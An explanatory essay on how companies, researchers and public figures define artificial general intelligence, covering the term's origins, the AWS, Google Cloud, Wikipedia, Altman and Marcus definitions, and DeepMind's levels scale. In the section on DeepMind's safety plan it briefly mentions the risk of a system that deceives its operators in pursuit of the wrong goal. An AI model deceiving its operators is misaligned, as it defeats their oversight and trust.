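# How companies and public figures define artificial general intelligence

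## Where the term comes from and what a definition of it must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with broad rather than specialised ability. People who use the term disagree about how broad and how strong that ability has to be. The disagreement matters in practice because several companies have made AGI their stated goal. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek among them in *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*.

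### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is competent only at the kind of task its makers built it for. *Artificial general intelligence*, by the engineering society IEEE, gives translation, protein-structure prediction and game play as examples. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a superb chess player but could do nothing else. Some early AI researchers had not expected a machine to excel at chess without broader abilities. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

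Combining narrow systems, however many, does not produce AGI either. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that a team builds by joining the best specialised programs together. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, though MIRI admits that much the same is true of individual people. On MIRI's account, the Kludge AI lacks the capacity to take on fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary environments, and to apply what it has learned in one field to another. So "general" refers to transferring knowledge between fields at least as much as to the number of things a system can do.

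Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain. This is usually a higher bar than AGI, since a machine that only matched an ordinary adult at everything would be general but not superintelligent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, distinguishes the two in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and says progress will probably continue past it. Other writers treat them as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, begins its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and describes an intellect far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain. In a text about security, "AGI" may therefore mean something much stronger than what a cloud company means by it.

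### From an arms-race warning to a research programme

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper is about how self-replicating factories would affect the balance of power, but a short section adds that AI could create the same dangers by itself. Gubrud reasoned that people limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A state that replaced them with computers would have a war machine that obeyed at once, and its rivals would feel pressure to move first.

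The definition follows from that worry. Gubrud used the term advanced AGI for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not copy the brain, be conscious or have any ability the job does not require.

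*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the paper in which Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale of AGI. It groups Gubrud's definition under analogies to the human brain and emphasizes the definition's concern with process. That is fair to the words about complexity and speed, but it rather misses the purpose, because Gubrud cared about whether a machine could take a person's place.

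The people who made the term popular had not heard of this paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less.

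The editors saw two problems with "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. They thought it implied that other systems were weak, which was unfairly dismissive of a program like Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of "artificial general intelligence" only some years later.

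*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives a rival account, crediting Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly with coining the term. The difference matters little, but Goertzel's account is probably safer because he gives the credit to someone else, whereas Voss co-wrote the paper that credits him.

According to Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, many of the researchers who adopted the term AGI meant the original "AI" and added the G to set it apart from problem-specific work. The founders of AI in the 1950s had aimed to build thinking machines. Wang explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, that mainstream AI turned from general-purpose systems to special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general-purpose systems had proved so difficult. Voss and Jovanović criticize narrow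 AI more sharply. They argue that the intelligence belongs to the programmer, who works out how to solve a problem and then codes the solution, and that the finished program cannot solve a different problem. About 40 of the researchers who adopted the term held a workshop in 2006, and they started a conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

They did not agree on a definition, then or later. In their introduction to a 2012 volume they edited on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as a question for the field to study, and expected different theoretical approaches to lead to different views of the concept.

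Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) make a common complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the term first meant robust, flexible competence in the face of novelty, that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years, and that some people have since weakened it, for instance by redefining AGI in economic terms. The history only partly supports them. Flexibility and learning were central for the group around Goertzel, Legg and Voss, but the oldest definition, Gubrud's, is about doing the work that people do in factories and armies, which is much closer to the economic reading than to the cognitive one. Appealing to the original meaning cannot settle what AGI is, because the term had at least two original meanings.

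### Five definitions in current use

Amazon's and Google's definitions come from their cloud-computing divisions, in AWS's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* and Google Cloud's *What is artificial general intelligence*. Wikipedia's definition opens its article on AGI. Altman's is in the first sentence of the OpenAI post already mentioned. The fifth is from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, who restated it in the newsletter post *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*.

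| Source | Shortest exact wording | Date | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | "software with human-like intelligence and the ability to self-teach" | Undated | Product page |
| Google (Google Cloud) | "the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can" | Undated | Product page |
| Wikipedia | "matches or surpasses human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks" | 2026 version | Encyclopedia |
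| Altman | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | 24 February 2023 | Company post |
| Marcus | "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" | 2023; first offered about 18 months earlier | Newsletter |

These documents serve different purposes, and not all five sentences are research targets. The two product pages exist to attract customers. AWS calls AGI a theoretical pursuit and a distant goal, then closes with a list of its services and the line "Get started with AGI by signing up for an AWS account today". Google Cloud's page ends with an offer of $300 in free credits. Vendors also have no strong reason to keep such pages current. The AWS page still classes generative AI as weak AI on the ground that nobody can repurpose it for other domains, which is untrue of today's general-purpose models.

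Such pages also do not reliably match what a company's own researchers say they are pursuing. VentureBeat's *Amazon digs into ambient and generalizable intelligence at re:MARS* covers a talk by Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for Amazon's Alexa assistant. Prasad made clear that by "generalizable intelligence" he did not mean an all-knowing, human-like AI. He wanted a system with attributes such as the ability to handle many tasks and adapt quickly to changing environments. The product page, however, uses "human-like" in its first sentence. "Amazon's definition" is thus shorthand for a sentence that Amazon published, and that sentence is not a reliable guide to what Amazon is trying to build.

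Wikipedia's editors describe how other people use a term, and they can change the description at any time. An older copy of its article *Artificial general intelligence* has an April 2024 notice on the passage about "AI-complete" problems, which supposedly only an AGI could solve. An editor had objected that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had arguably solved most of these problems already.

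Altman's sentence carries more weight because it explains the mission of a company that is trying to build AGI. Still, it is an aside between two dashes, and OpenAI's 2018 charter has a more formal definition, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Marcus was writing to win an argument. He was responding to Legg's claim that AGI was not far off, and he wanted a standard that would be hard to declare met too early. Around the time he first offered the definition, he had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with criteria for deciding it. Someone in that position can be expected to choose a demanding definition, though that does not make it wrong.

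### What a definition has to settle

Some people think defining AGI is hopeless. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives no definition because the notion is so contested. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but replies that some systems can still be more general than others. That seems right, and it is enough to work with. But it means that a phrase like "human-level" sounds like a measurement while omitting most of what a measurement requires. Anyone who defines AGI takes a position on seven matters, whether or not they mention them.

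A definition of AGI must settle which person or group the machine is compared with. Legg's 2023 definition, which Marcus quotes, is "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", whereas METR uses AGI for AI that automates most non-physical work "at an expert level". A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would meet Legg's standard for that task but not METR's.

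A definition must also settle its task scope, the set of tasks that count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes the scope in advance, with components of cognition that each carry 10% of the score. Most people instead use a word like "any" or "most", and the choice matters a great deal, because a system that fails at one task can still meet a definition that says "most" but not one that says "any". Scope also interacts with the reference human, because no human has expert skill across all occupations. MIRI favoured an "employment test", proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, of whether machines could do economically important jobs. MIRI noted that probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of such jobs.

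A definition must settle whether it matters how the machine gets its results. "Human-level" refers only to performance, while "human-like" implies some resemblance in how the system thinks or learns. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. The matching ratings count as success if only performance matters, but the difference in method counts against the models if the process matters.

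A related choice is whether to emphasise the skills a system already has or its ability to acquire more. Voss and Jovanović put nearly all the weight on the ability to acquire more, and want a system to learn in real time throughout its life. This is usually called continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills or knowledge after training and release. Goertzel's "robot college student test", which MIRI describes, centres on this ability, because the machine has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn the degree.

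Autonomy is how much the system does without a person to set up the task, check the work and correct it. Two systems might produce the same market report, one from a single instruction and the other after forty rounds of correction. The two would be equivalent under a definition that mentions only the quality of the output.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats a task or attempts an unfamiliar version of it. An average score doesn't show this consistency. Marcus points out that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better at sums than the average human, since a calculator has to be right every time.

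Last, a definition must settle whether AGI needs a body. Voss and Jovanović propose a "Helen-Hawking" model, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, in which a system has human-level cognition but not human-level senses or dexterity, and can work through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Goertzel and colleagues once suggested the "coffee test", in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house, find the coffee machine, the coffee and whatever else it needs, and make a cup. A system could meet Voss and Jovanović's definition and still fail this test.

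## Human-like intelligence in Amazon's definition

On a strict reading, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sets the highest bar of the five, because its page extends to emotion, taste and smell. AWS opens the page by defining AGI as a field of theoretical research that tries to create human-like, self-teaching software. Taken literally, this means no system could ever be AGI, but AWS also refers to "an AGI system", so it is fair to read the sentence as describing what the field is trying to produce.

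### What AWS requires and what it lists as a challenge

| Requirement | AWS's wording | Part of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like intelligence | "human-like intelligence" | Definition |
| Self-teaching | "the ability to self-teach" | Definition |
| Unfamiliar problems | "tasks that it is not necessarily trained or developed for" | Definition |
| Self-control | "autonomous self-control" | Definition |
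| Self-understanding | "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" | Definition |
| Links between fields | Current models "cannot make connections between domains" | Challenges |
| Emotion | "Creativity requires emotional thinking" | Challenges |
| Human senses | "must perceive the world as humans do" | Challenges |
| Physical interaction | "interact physically with the external environment" | Challenges |

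Under "challenges", AWS says that AGI "requires" physical interaction. This is a stronger claim than the heading suggests, since a challenge is not necessarily a requirement. Elsewhere on the page, AWS attributes a similar idea to a single school of researchers, who think a system can reach AGI only by learning through a body, and it describes four other approaches without that condition.

These passages are hard to reconcile, and it seems better to leave the body out of the definition, as Voss and Jovanović do in their "Helen-Hawking" model. AWS illustrates what robotics would add with an arm that can peel an orange, a task Stephen Hawking could not do for most of his adult life.

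AWS does not explain self-control or self-understanding. Self-control presumably means that the system can complete a task, and correct or stop itself, without human help. Self-understanding could mean only that the system has an accurate picture of its own abilities. A developer could test that by having the system predict which tasks it will fail and comparing the predictions with the results. If AWS meant that the system is aware of itself as a conscious subject, there is no accepted test for that.

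### "Human-like" as a claim about process

"Human-like" describes how a system reaches an answer. For example, a calculator and a schoolchild both get 408 when they multiply 17 by 24. The calculator is at least human-level at this multiplication, but it is not human-like, because it switches circuits in binary while the child works through tens and units.

AWS doesn't specify how the system should resemble humans, such as in its mechanism, the way it learns or the kind of mistakes it makes. The passage on emotion suggests that process matters to AWS. It argues that people respond in conversation to what they sense emotionally, whereas language models generate text from patterns in their training data. This comparison doesn't concern the quality of the reply, so a chatbot that wrote better condolence letters than most people would still lack something on this argument. Other phrases on the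 page, such as "human cognitive levels", are about performance, so AWS probably did not choose between process and performance.

If "human-like" refers strictly to how a system thinks, a machine that did every job people do at least as well as they do, but through processes unlike human thought, would not be AGI. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, because the machine would have all the economic and military effects that make people care about AGI.

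David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco until February 2026, described an existing small-scale example in an August 2025 interview with Alex Heath, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. DeepMind had a program play the board game Go against itself repeatedly and rewarded it for strategies that beat its earlier versions. The program then made moves against the world champion that no human had ever seen.

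Researchers at Amazon's lab expected the same of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In *Useful General Intelligence*, a 2025 conference talk, Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at the lab, predicted that agents would discover entirely new ways to use computers. Perszyk was content with this because the aim was to complement people. Perception was the exception, because an agent that works in its own way still has to interpret the screen as its user does, down to the meaning of an unlabelled icon. This is a practical reason for agents to resemble people somewhat, but much less than "human-like intelligence" implies.

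A machine might learn as a child does, by exploring, copying adults, asking questions and generalising from a handful of examples, but still be unable to fill in a tax return after five years. It would meet AWS's opening sentence, because it is human-like and teaches itself, but fail the later requirement to solve complex problems. Whether it should be called AGI probably depends on whether it keeps improving. If it does so as children do, it could matter more than many machines that outperform it today, but if it stays at the level of a five-year-old, its makers will have shown that learning like a human is not enough.

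The main objection to a process definition is that nobody can check whether a machine meets it. People cannot observe thinking directly, even in each other, and there is no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. If a company called its system human-like and a critic disagreed, no test result would settle the dispute. Partly because of this problem, Google DeepMind's researchers defined AGI by capability rather than process.

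Those who think process matters can reply that how a system works may predict how it will handle something new. Luan made a version of this argument about language models. Their basic training is to predict the next word in existing text, so a model learns which word tends to follow similar words but not why it is the right one. Luan thought this was fine for chat. An agent that makes decisions also needs to learn what its actions cause, and Luan argued that it can only do so by trial and error. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' comparison of news ratings is a milder example, since the models' ratings often matched people's until there was little evidence to go on.

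The reply is right that process is useful evidence, but that doesn't mean the process must be human. No person learns Go by playing as many games as DeepMind's program did, yet that process produced something new. Developers can also test novelty more directly, with tasks kept out of training. Amazon (2026) did this with Ergo, the AI model it released on 1 December 2026, using work from its own businesses, from retail to chip design. Such tests measure only the kinds of novelty their designers thought to include. For other kinds, knowing how a system works still helps people decide whether to trust it, but how it works isn't part of what AGI means.

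### What "self-teach" requires

"Self-teach" could mean learning within a conversation, training that the developer runs, or continual learning after release. These differ in what changes inside the system and who is responsible for the change.

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it responds, and learning within a conversation does not change them. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game with a few sample hands, the model may then play correctly. But the rules are only in the text that the model is processing, so it cannot use them in a new conversation that doesn't include that text.

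Retraining changes the model's weights. The developer collects examples or builds a practice environment, trains the model further, tests it and releases a new version. One form of retraining is fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on narrower data. The model keeps the new skill, but the developer decides what to teach and when.

Amazon's lab automated much of this work. Its engineers built "gyms", simulated versions of the software that office workers use, such as accounting programs, medical-record systems and computer-aided design. Luan told Heath that the model proposes a goal inside a simulator, attempts it and receives a reward if it succeeds, for example by calculating depreciation correctly. The lab's podcast page, *Tune in*, describes a further step, in which one agent explores the web for tasks at the limit of its current ability and another learns from them.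 The researchers drew parallels with child development.

Learning in simulators is close to self-teaching, but it is still training before release, and people built the simulators and decided what counted as success. Luan called learning from consequences one of the big missing pieces for AGI. To supply it, he proposed a better training method rather than a product that keeps learning while customers use it.

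AWS seems to require continual learning, in which a system gains lasting new skills after release, but the wording is somewhat ambiguous. AWS wants a system that can learn new skills and work without manual intervention on problems it was not taught to solve when it was created. Learning a skill normally means keeping it, and an employee who had to relearn the filing system every morning would not have learned it. However, AWS also mentions theories in which a system handles unfamiliar tasks "without additional training", and learning within a conversation could satisfy that. A chatbot that saves notes and rereads them later is a borderline case, since the information lasts but the model's underlying ability may not improve.

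To meet this reading, a developer would have to build several abilities that ordinary training does not provide. The system needs a way to decide which experiences to keep, because users will make mistakes and sometimes lie. It has to judge its own success where no engineer has defined a reward. It must also avoid catastrophic forgetting, a common failure in which a neural network's new learning overwrites old skills. A system that keeps changing also poses a safety problem, because it is no longer the one the developer tested before release.

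Showing that a system can teach itself would be simpler than building one that can. The developer would pick a skill the system lacks, record its failure, and give it the time and materials a person would get. Weeks later, in a new session and without any engineer having intervened, the system should succeed at new versions of the task and do as well as before on its old tasks. A high score on release day, even on a difficult test, would not show that the system can learn this way.

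### AWS's statements about current AI

AWS illustrates the limits of current systems by saying that models trained in image recognition and generation cannot build websites. This is still true of a pure image generator, such as Amazon's own Nova Canvas. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canvas was among the models that Amazon decided to retire in July 2026 in favour of a single frontier model. But AWS's statement is a poor description of AI in general. OpenAI showed as early as March 2023 that GPT-4 could turn a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a working web page, which takes both image recognition and web programming.

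Ergo's web page is more elaborate, though Amazon presents Ergo as a coding and agent model, not an image model. Amazon reports that Ergo wrote a page from a single 31-word prompt where a person can play chess against the computer, and that its counts of legal moves exactly matched the standard reference figures. The task combines the rules of chess with web programming, which also undermines AWS's broader claim that current models cannot make connections between domains. However, Ergo's abilities are uneven. It scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, but 21.3% on the science benchmark Terminal-Bench Science, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%.

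AWS also states that a developer must fine-tune a language model on medical data before it can work consistently as a medical chatbot. "Must" is too strong, because in 2023 Microsoft researchers used prompting alone to get GPT-4 to outscore Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine, on a standard set of medical exam questions. Exam scores do not show that a chatbot will be consistent with real patients, so the weaker claim that specialised training can help may still hold.

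Amazon's executives make that weaker claim themselves. Peter DeSantis, who took charge of Amazon's AI models in December 2025, told Amazon's news site early in 2026 that a model that works well for shopping does not automatically work for the voice assistant Alexa. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that when Ergo came out, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos invited customers to fine-tune it and build it into their products. This is good commercial advice, but it does not show that today's models are narrow, because people with a general education also need training for a particular job.

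### What Amazon's AGI organisation set out to build

Fortune (2025) traces Amazon's AGI organisation to a scramble, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, to develop a competitive language model that could revive Alexa, a more immediate goal than human-like intelligence. The San Francisco lab followed in December 2024. Luan and Abbeel wrote in *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco* that it would initially focus on useful agents that act in the digital and physical worlds. They wanted agents to learn from human feedback, correct their own course and infer what people want. These aims overlap with AWS's "self-control" but don't include emotion or self-understanding.

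Luan told Heath he would consider AGI basically achieved once a model could help people with "anything they want to do on a computer". He contrasted this milestone with OpenAI's aim of outperforming people at economically valuable work, and said he wanted a "universal teammate" for every knowledge worker. He was not very interested in whether AGI could improve itself, except as a scientist.

The word "help" sets a low standard, because a chatbot that gives mediocre advice on every computer task already helps with all of them. Luan set a much higher standard in other remarks. He wanted people to delegate a large part of their daily work and described the end state as about 99% reliability on valuable computer tasks. A model with fixed weights, no body and methods completely unlike a human's could still meet that standard, but it would fail AWS's definition if "self-teach" means continual learning.

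Perszyk came closer to the product page, saying the lab was aiming for AI that more closely resembles human intelligence. But Perszyk also said the lab did not want to replicate people, and argued that general intelligence is social and cannot exist inside a single person or model. If that is right, no piece of software could have AGI on its own, and AWS is wrong to look for it there. This view explains why the lab cared about how agents and people work together, but it makes "AGI" nearly useless as a product label.

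Amazon's senior executives have been less specific. In a December 2025 message to employees that Amazon published, chief executive Andy Jassy put "the team we've called 'AGI'" under DeSantis, together with chips and quantum computing, but did not define the term. Luan left two months later. In a farewell post quoted in The Verge's *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving*, he said he was leaving because AGI was "so close", which is hard to reconcile with AWS's description of AGI as a "distant goal". In June, according to Amazon (2026), DeSantis disagreed with people who expect AGI within years and thought AI needed "a couple more orders of magnitude" of improvement. He also wanted AI to respond at the speed of human conversation and understand gestures and stammering, but he presented these human-like abilities as something future products would need, not as a test of AGI.

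Amazon closed the San Francisco lab in July 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described it as a team set up to chase human-level AI and took the closure as a retreat from that race. Amazon may be retreating, and it has put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic and has also invested in OpenAI. But Luan and Abbeel had announced a lab for useful agents, so closing it is weak evidence that Amazon has given up on human-like intelligence. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) printed a statement in which Amazon described the work as "building large AI models" and the cuts as a sharper focus on what matters to customers.

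The AGI name remained in use after the lab ended. In December 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) still identified DeSantis as the head of AWS's artificial general intelligence unit. By then, Amazon was promoting Ergo as a fast, low-cost model for software development and business agents.

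## Human-level intelligence in the definitions of Google and Wikipedia

Google Cloud and Wikipedia both define AGI mainly by what it can do, so a machine that thinks nothing like a person can qualify. This avoids most of the problems with the term "human-like". But a human-level definition still has to specify which humans the machine must equal, and at which tasks. People at Google have given several widely different answers.

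### Google Cloud's "any intellectual task"

Google Cloud defines AGI as the hypothetical intelligence of a machine that can "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". Here "a human being" could equally well mean an ordinary person or anyone at all, and the difference matters a lot because "any" allows no exceptions. To match an ordinary person, the machine has to be able to plan a holiday, follow an argument and explain a joke. If the phrase means anyone at all, the machine must also be able to prove research-level theorems and interpret live between Finnish and Korean, because somebody can do each of these.

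"Understand or learn" is much more lenient. Most people understand what a simultaneous interpreter does but could not do the job. Because of the "or", a machine that could describe every job but do none of them would technically pass. Google Cloud presumably means that the machine could learn to do the task, but even then it might have no useful skills when released. The definition also sets no limit on how much teaching the machine may need. A law student learns to review contracts in a few years, but a machine that needed ten million annotated contracts and a team of engineers would, in a sense, have learned it too.

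In its next sentence, Google Cloud adds that AGI "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain", which brings back the human-like idea. The word "mimic" suggests copying, although a machine could have the same abilities as the brain by other means. The first sentence is probably the better guide to what Google Cloud means, because it describes what the machine can do, while the second only describes an aim.

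Google probably took this definition from Wikipedia, whose article on AGI opened in July 2022 with exactly the same eleven words, from "understand" to "can". Google Cloud's page is undated, so Wikipedia may have copied Google, but it seems more likely that a marketing team borrowed from an encyclopedia. AWS took the wording of its self-understanding and self-control requirements from a passage in Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). This borrowing is one more reason not to read either cloud page as its company's own view. Researchers at Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, have published several definitions of their own, which are a better source for Google's view.

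### The six principles behind "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues built their 2023 scale after reviewing nine earlier definitions and related ideas, from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from the review:

1. A definition should be about capabilities, not processes. The machine need not think or understand as people do, and it need not be conscious.
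2. It should cover both generality and performance. Breadth is not enough if the answers are often wrong, which was their reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. By metacognitive tasks they mean such things as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
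4. It should be about potential, not deployment. A machine that could do a job counts even if the law stops anyone from using it.
5. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if other tasks are easier to score. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
6. It should describe a path with several stages, like the standard levels of driving automation, and not a single finishing line.

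Most of these principles are sensible, and the fourth is especially useful. If AGI required deployment, a government could postpone it indefinitely by banning deployment, even though the technology would be no less capable. However, the fourth principle conflicts somewhat with the fifth. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as "Expert" but thought it might only be "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results. A rating could reflect what a system can do for skilled users or what ordinary users get from it, and the principles support both.

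In their third principle, Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They do require the ability to learn, reasoning that no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. A chatbot that was excellent at a thousand tasks but could not learn a new one would have trouble meeting this principle.

### Performance levels and percentiles

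The scale's two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below, which show the state of AI in 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
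| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

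A general system reaches a level when it performs at that standard on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better or worse on the rest. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues classed it as Emerging AGI because it was not yet Competent in most areas, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They call a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence.

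"Levels of AGI" says that Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's definition seems closer to level 4. It does not say at which level AGI begins. It counts even a level 1 system as a kind of AGI, so anyone who announces that "DeepMind's definition" has been met needs to give the level.

The scale is harder than it looks because it compares a system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill each task requires. A system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in fifty can program, the median programmer is better at programming than about 99% of all adults, since 98% cannot program at all and half of the remaining 2% are worse. A "Competent" system, at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, would have a range of skills that probably no human has ever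 had.

Morris and colleagues do not always apply this rule. They justified DALL-E 2's Expert rating by noting that its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most people can hardly draw, and the 90th percentile of people who can is a much higher standard. If even Morris and colleagues sometimes compare AI with people in general instead of skilled adults, other users of the scale will probably do the same.

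Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from AI as a tool that a person fully controls to AI as an independent agent. It is rated separately from capability because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. On this view, a machine that answered every question at an expert level but acted only when a person told it to could still be AGI.

### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues decided against proposing a benchmark for their scale because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex and needed a wider range of people. They left open which tasks count, how many a system must pass and whether some, such as learning, are required. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate the levels as "a very practical, empirical definition". The levels are practical, but they are not really an empirical definition until somebody can use them to get a result.

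The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks are enough. Each level requires a system to succeed at "most" tasks, which normally means more than half. Later, Morris and colleagues say they expect a system to need "a very high percentage" of a benchmark's tasks, though probably not 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first standard but clearly fail the second.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the DeepMind scale for having five grades of performance but treating generality as either narrow or general. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), offers five degrees of generality. The criticism is a good one, because a system that could do all office work but nothing else is far more general than a chess program and far less general than a person, yet the scale has no natural place for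 it. Finer grades of breadth would still depend on how one counts tasks, since writing an email and writing a letter could be one task or two.

DeepMind also controls the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several frameworks for judging AGI claims, credits the levels with addressing generality and autonomy explicitly. It objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that no set procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. DeepMind has already renamed level 4. That change was harmless, but nothing would prevent the company from revising the levels to suit itself if it wanted to announce AGI or keep a rival from announcing it.

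### The level in DeepMind's safety plan

In April 2025, DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for making AGI safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) chose level 4, "Exceptional AGI", as a concrete picture of the system they were planning for. They describe it as matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They present this level as an illustration, not as the point where AGI begins, and note that different dangerous abilities may appear at different levels.

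A high bar makes sense for this purpose. The extreme risks that the 2023 paper discusses, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, are most likely to emerge at level 4 and above. A plan that works for a very capable system will probably also work for most weaker ones. But people who read only the title may take "AGI" in it to mean something near the ordinary human level.

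Shah and colleagues also leave some risks out of their plan, for later research, because those risks depend on abilities that AI did not yet seem close to having. One such risk is that a system changes its goals as it learns powerful new concepts during use. They acknowledge that people can already form new concepts from experience. So a system could reach the 99th percentile on a wide range of tasks and still lack an ability that ordinary humans have, and a system with every human ability would partly fall outside the plan.

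### A profile of ten cognitive faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to measure progress that starts from human psychology. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or text), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. As in 2023, the framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

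Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. They then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten scores. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private so that they cannot leak into a model's training data, and want an independent third party to check the tasks and results.

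Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, rather than the "skilled adults" of 2023. On a question about company law, the 2023 scale compares a machine with people who know company law, while most people in this sample would not. The same system could therefore look mediocre on the 2023 scale but outstanding against this sample.

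The newer framework is stricter in another respect. According to the framework, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations, but a serious weakness in even one would probably leave it unable to do some things that most people can do. This seems right for faculties like memory and learning, on which nearly everything else depends. Under a definition that requires only "most" tasks, a system might make up for a bad memory by being good at enough other things.

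Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would be AGI. Their three examples are a system that falls below the median in at least one area, one above the median in every area, and one at the 99th percentile in every area. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions even from the last. They also found that existing tests had large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so the framework was still mostly a plan for testing.

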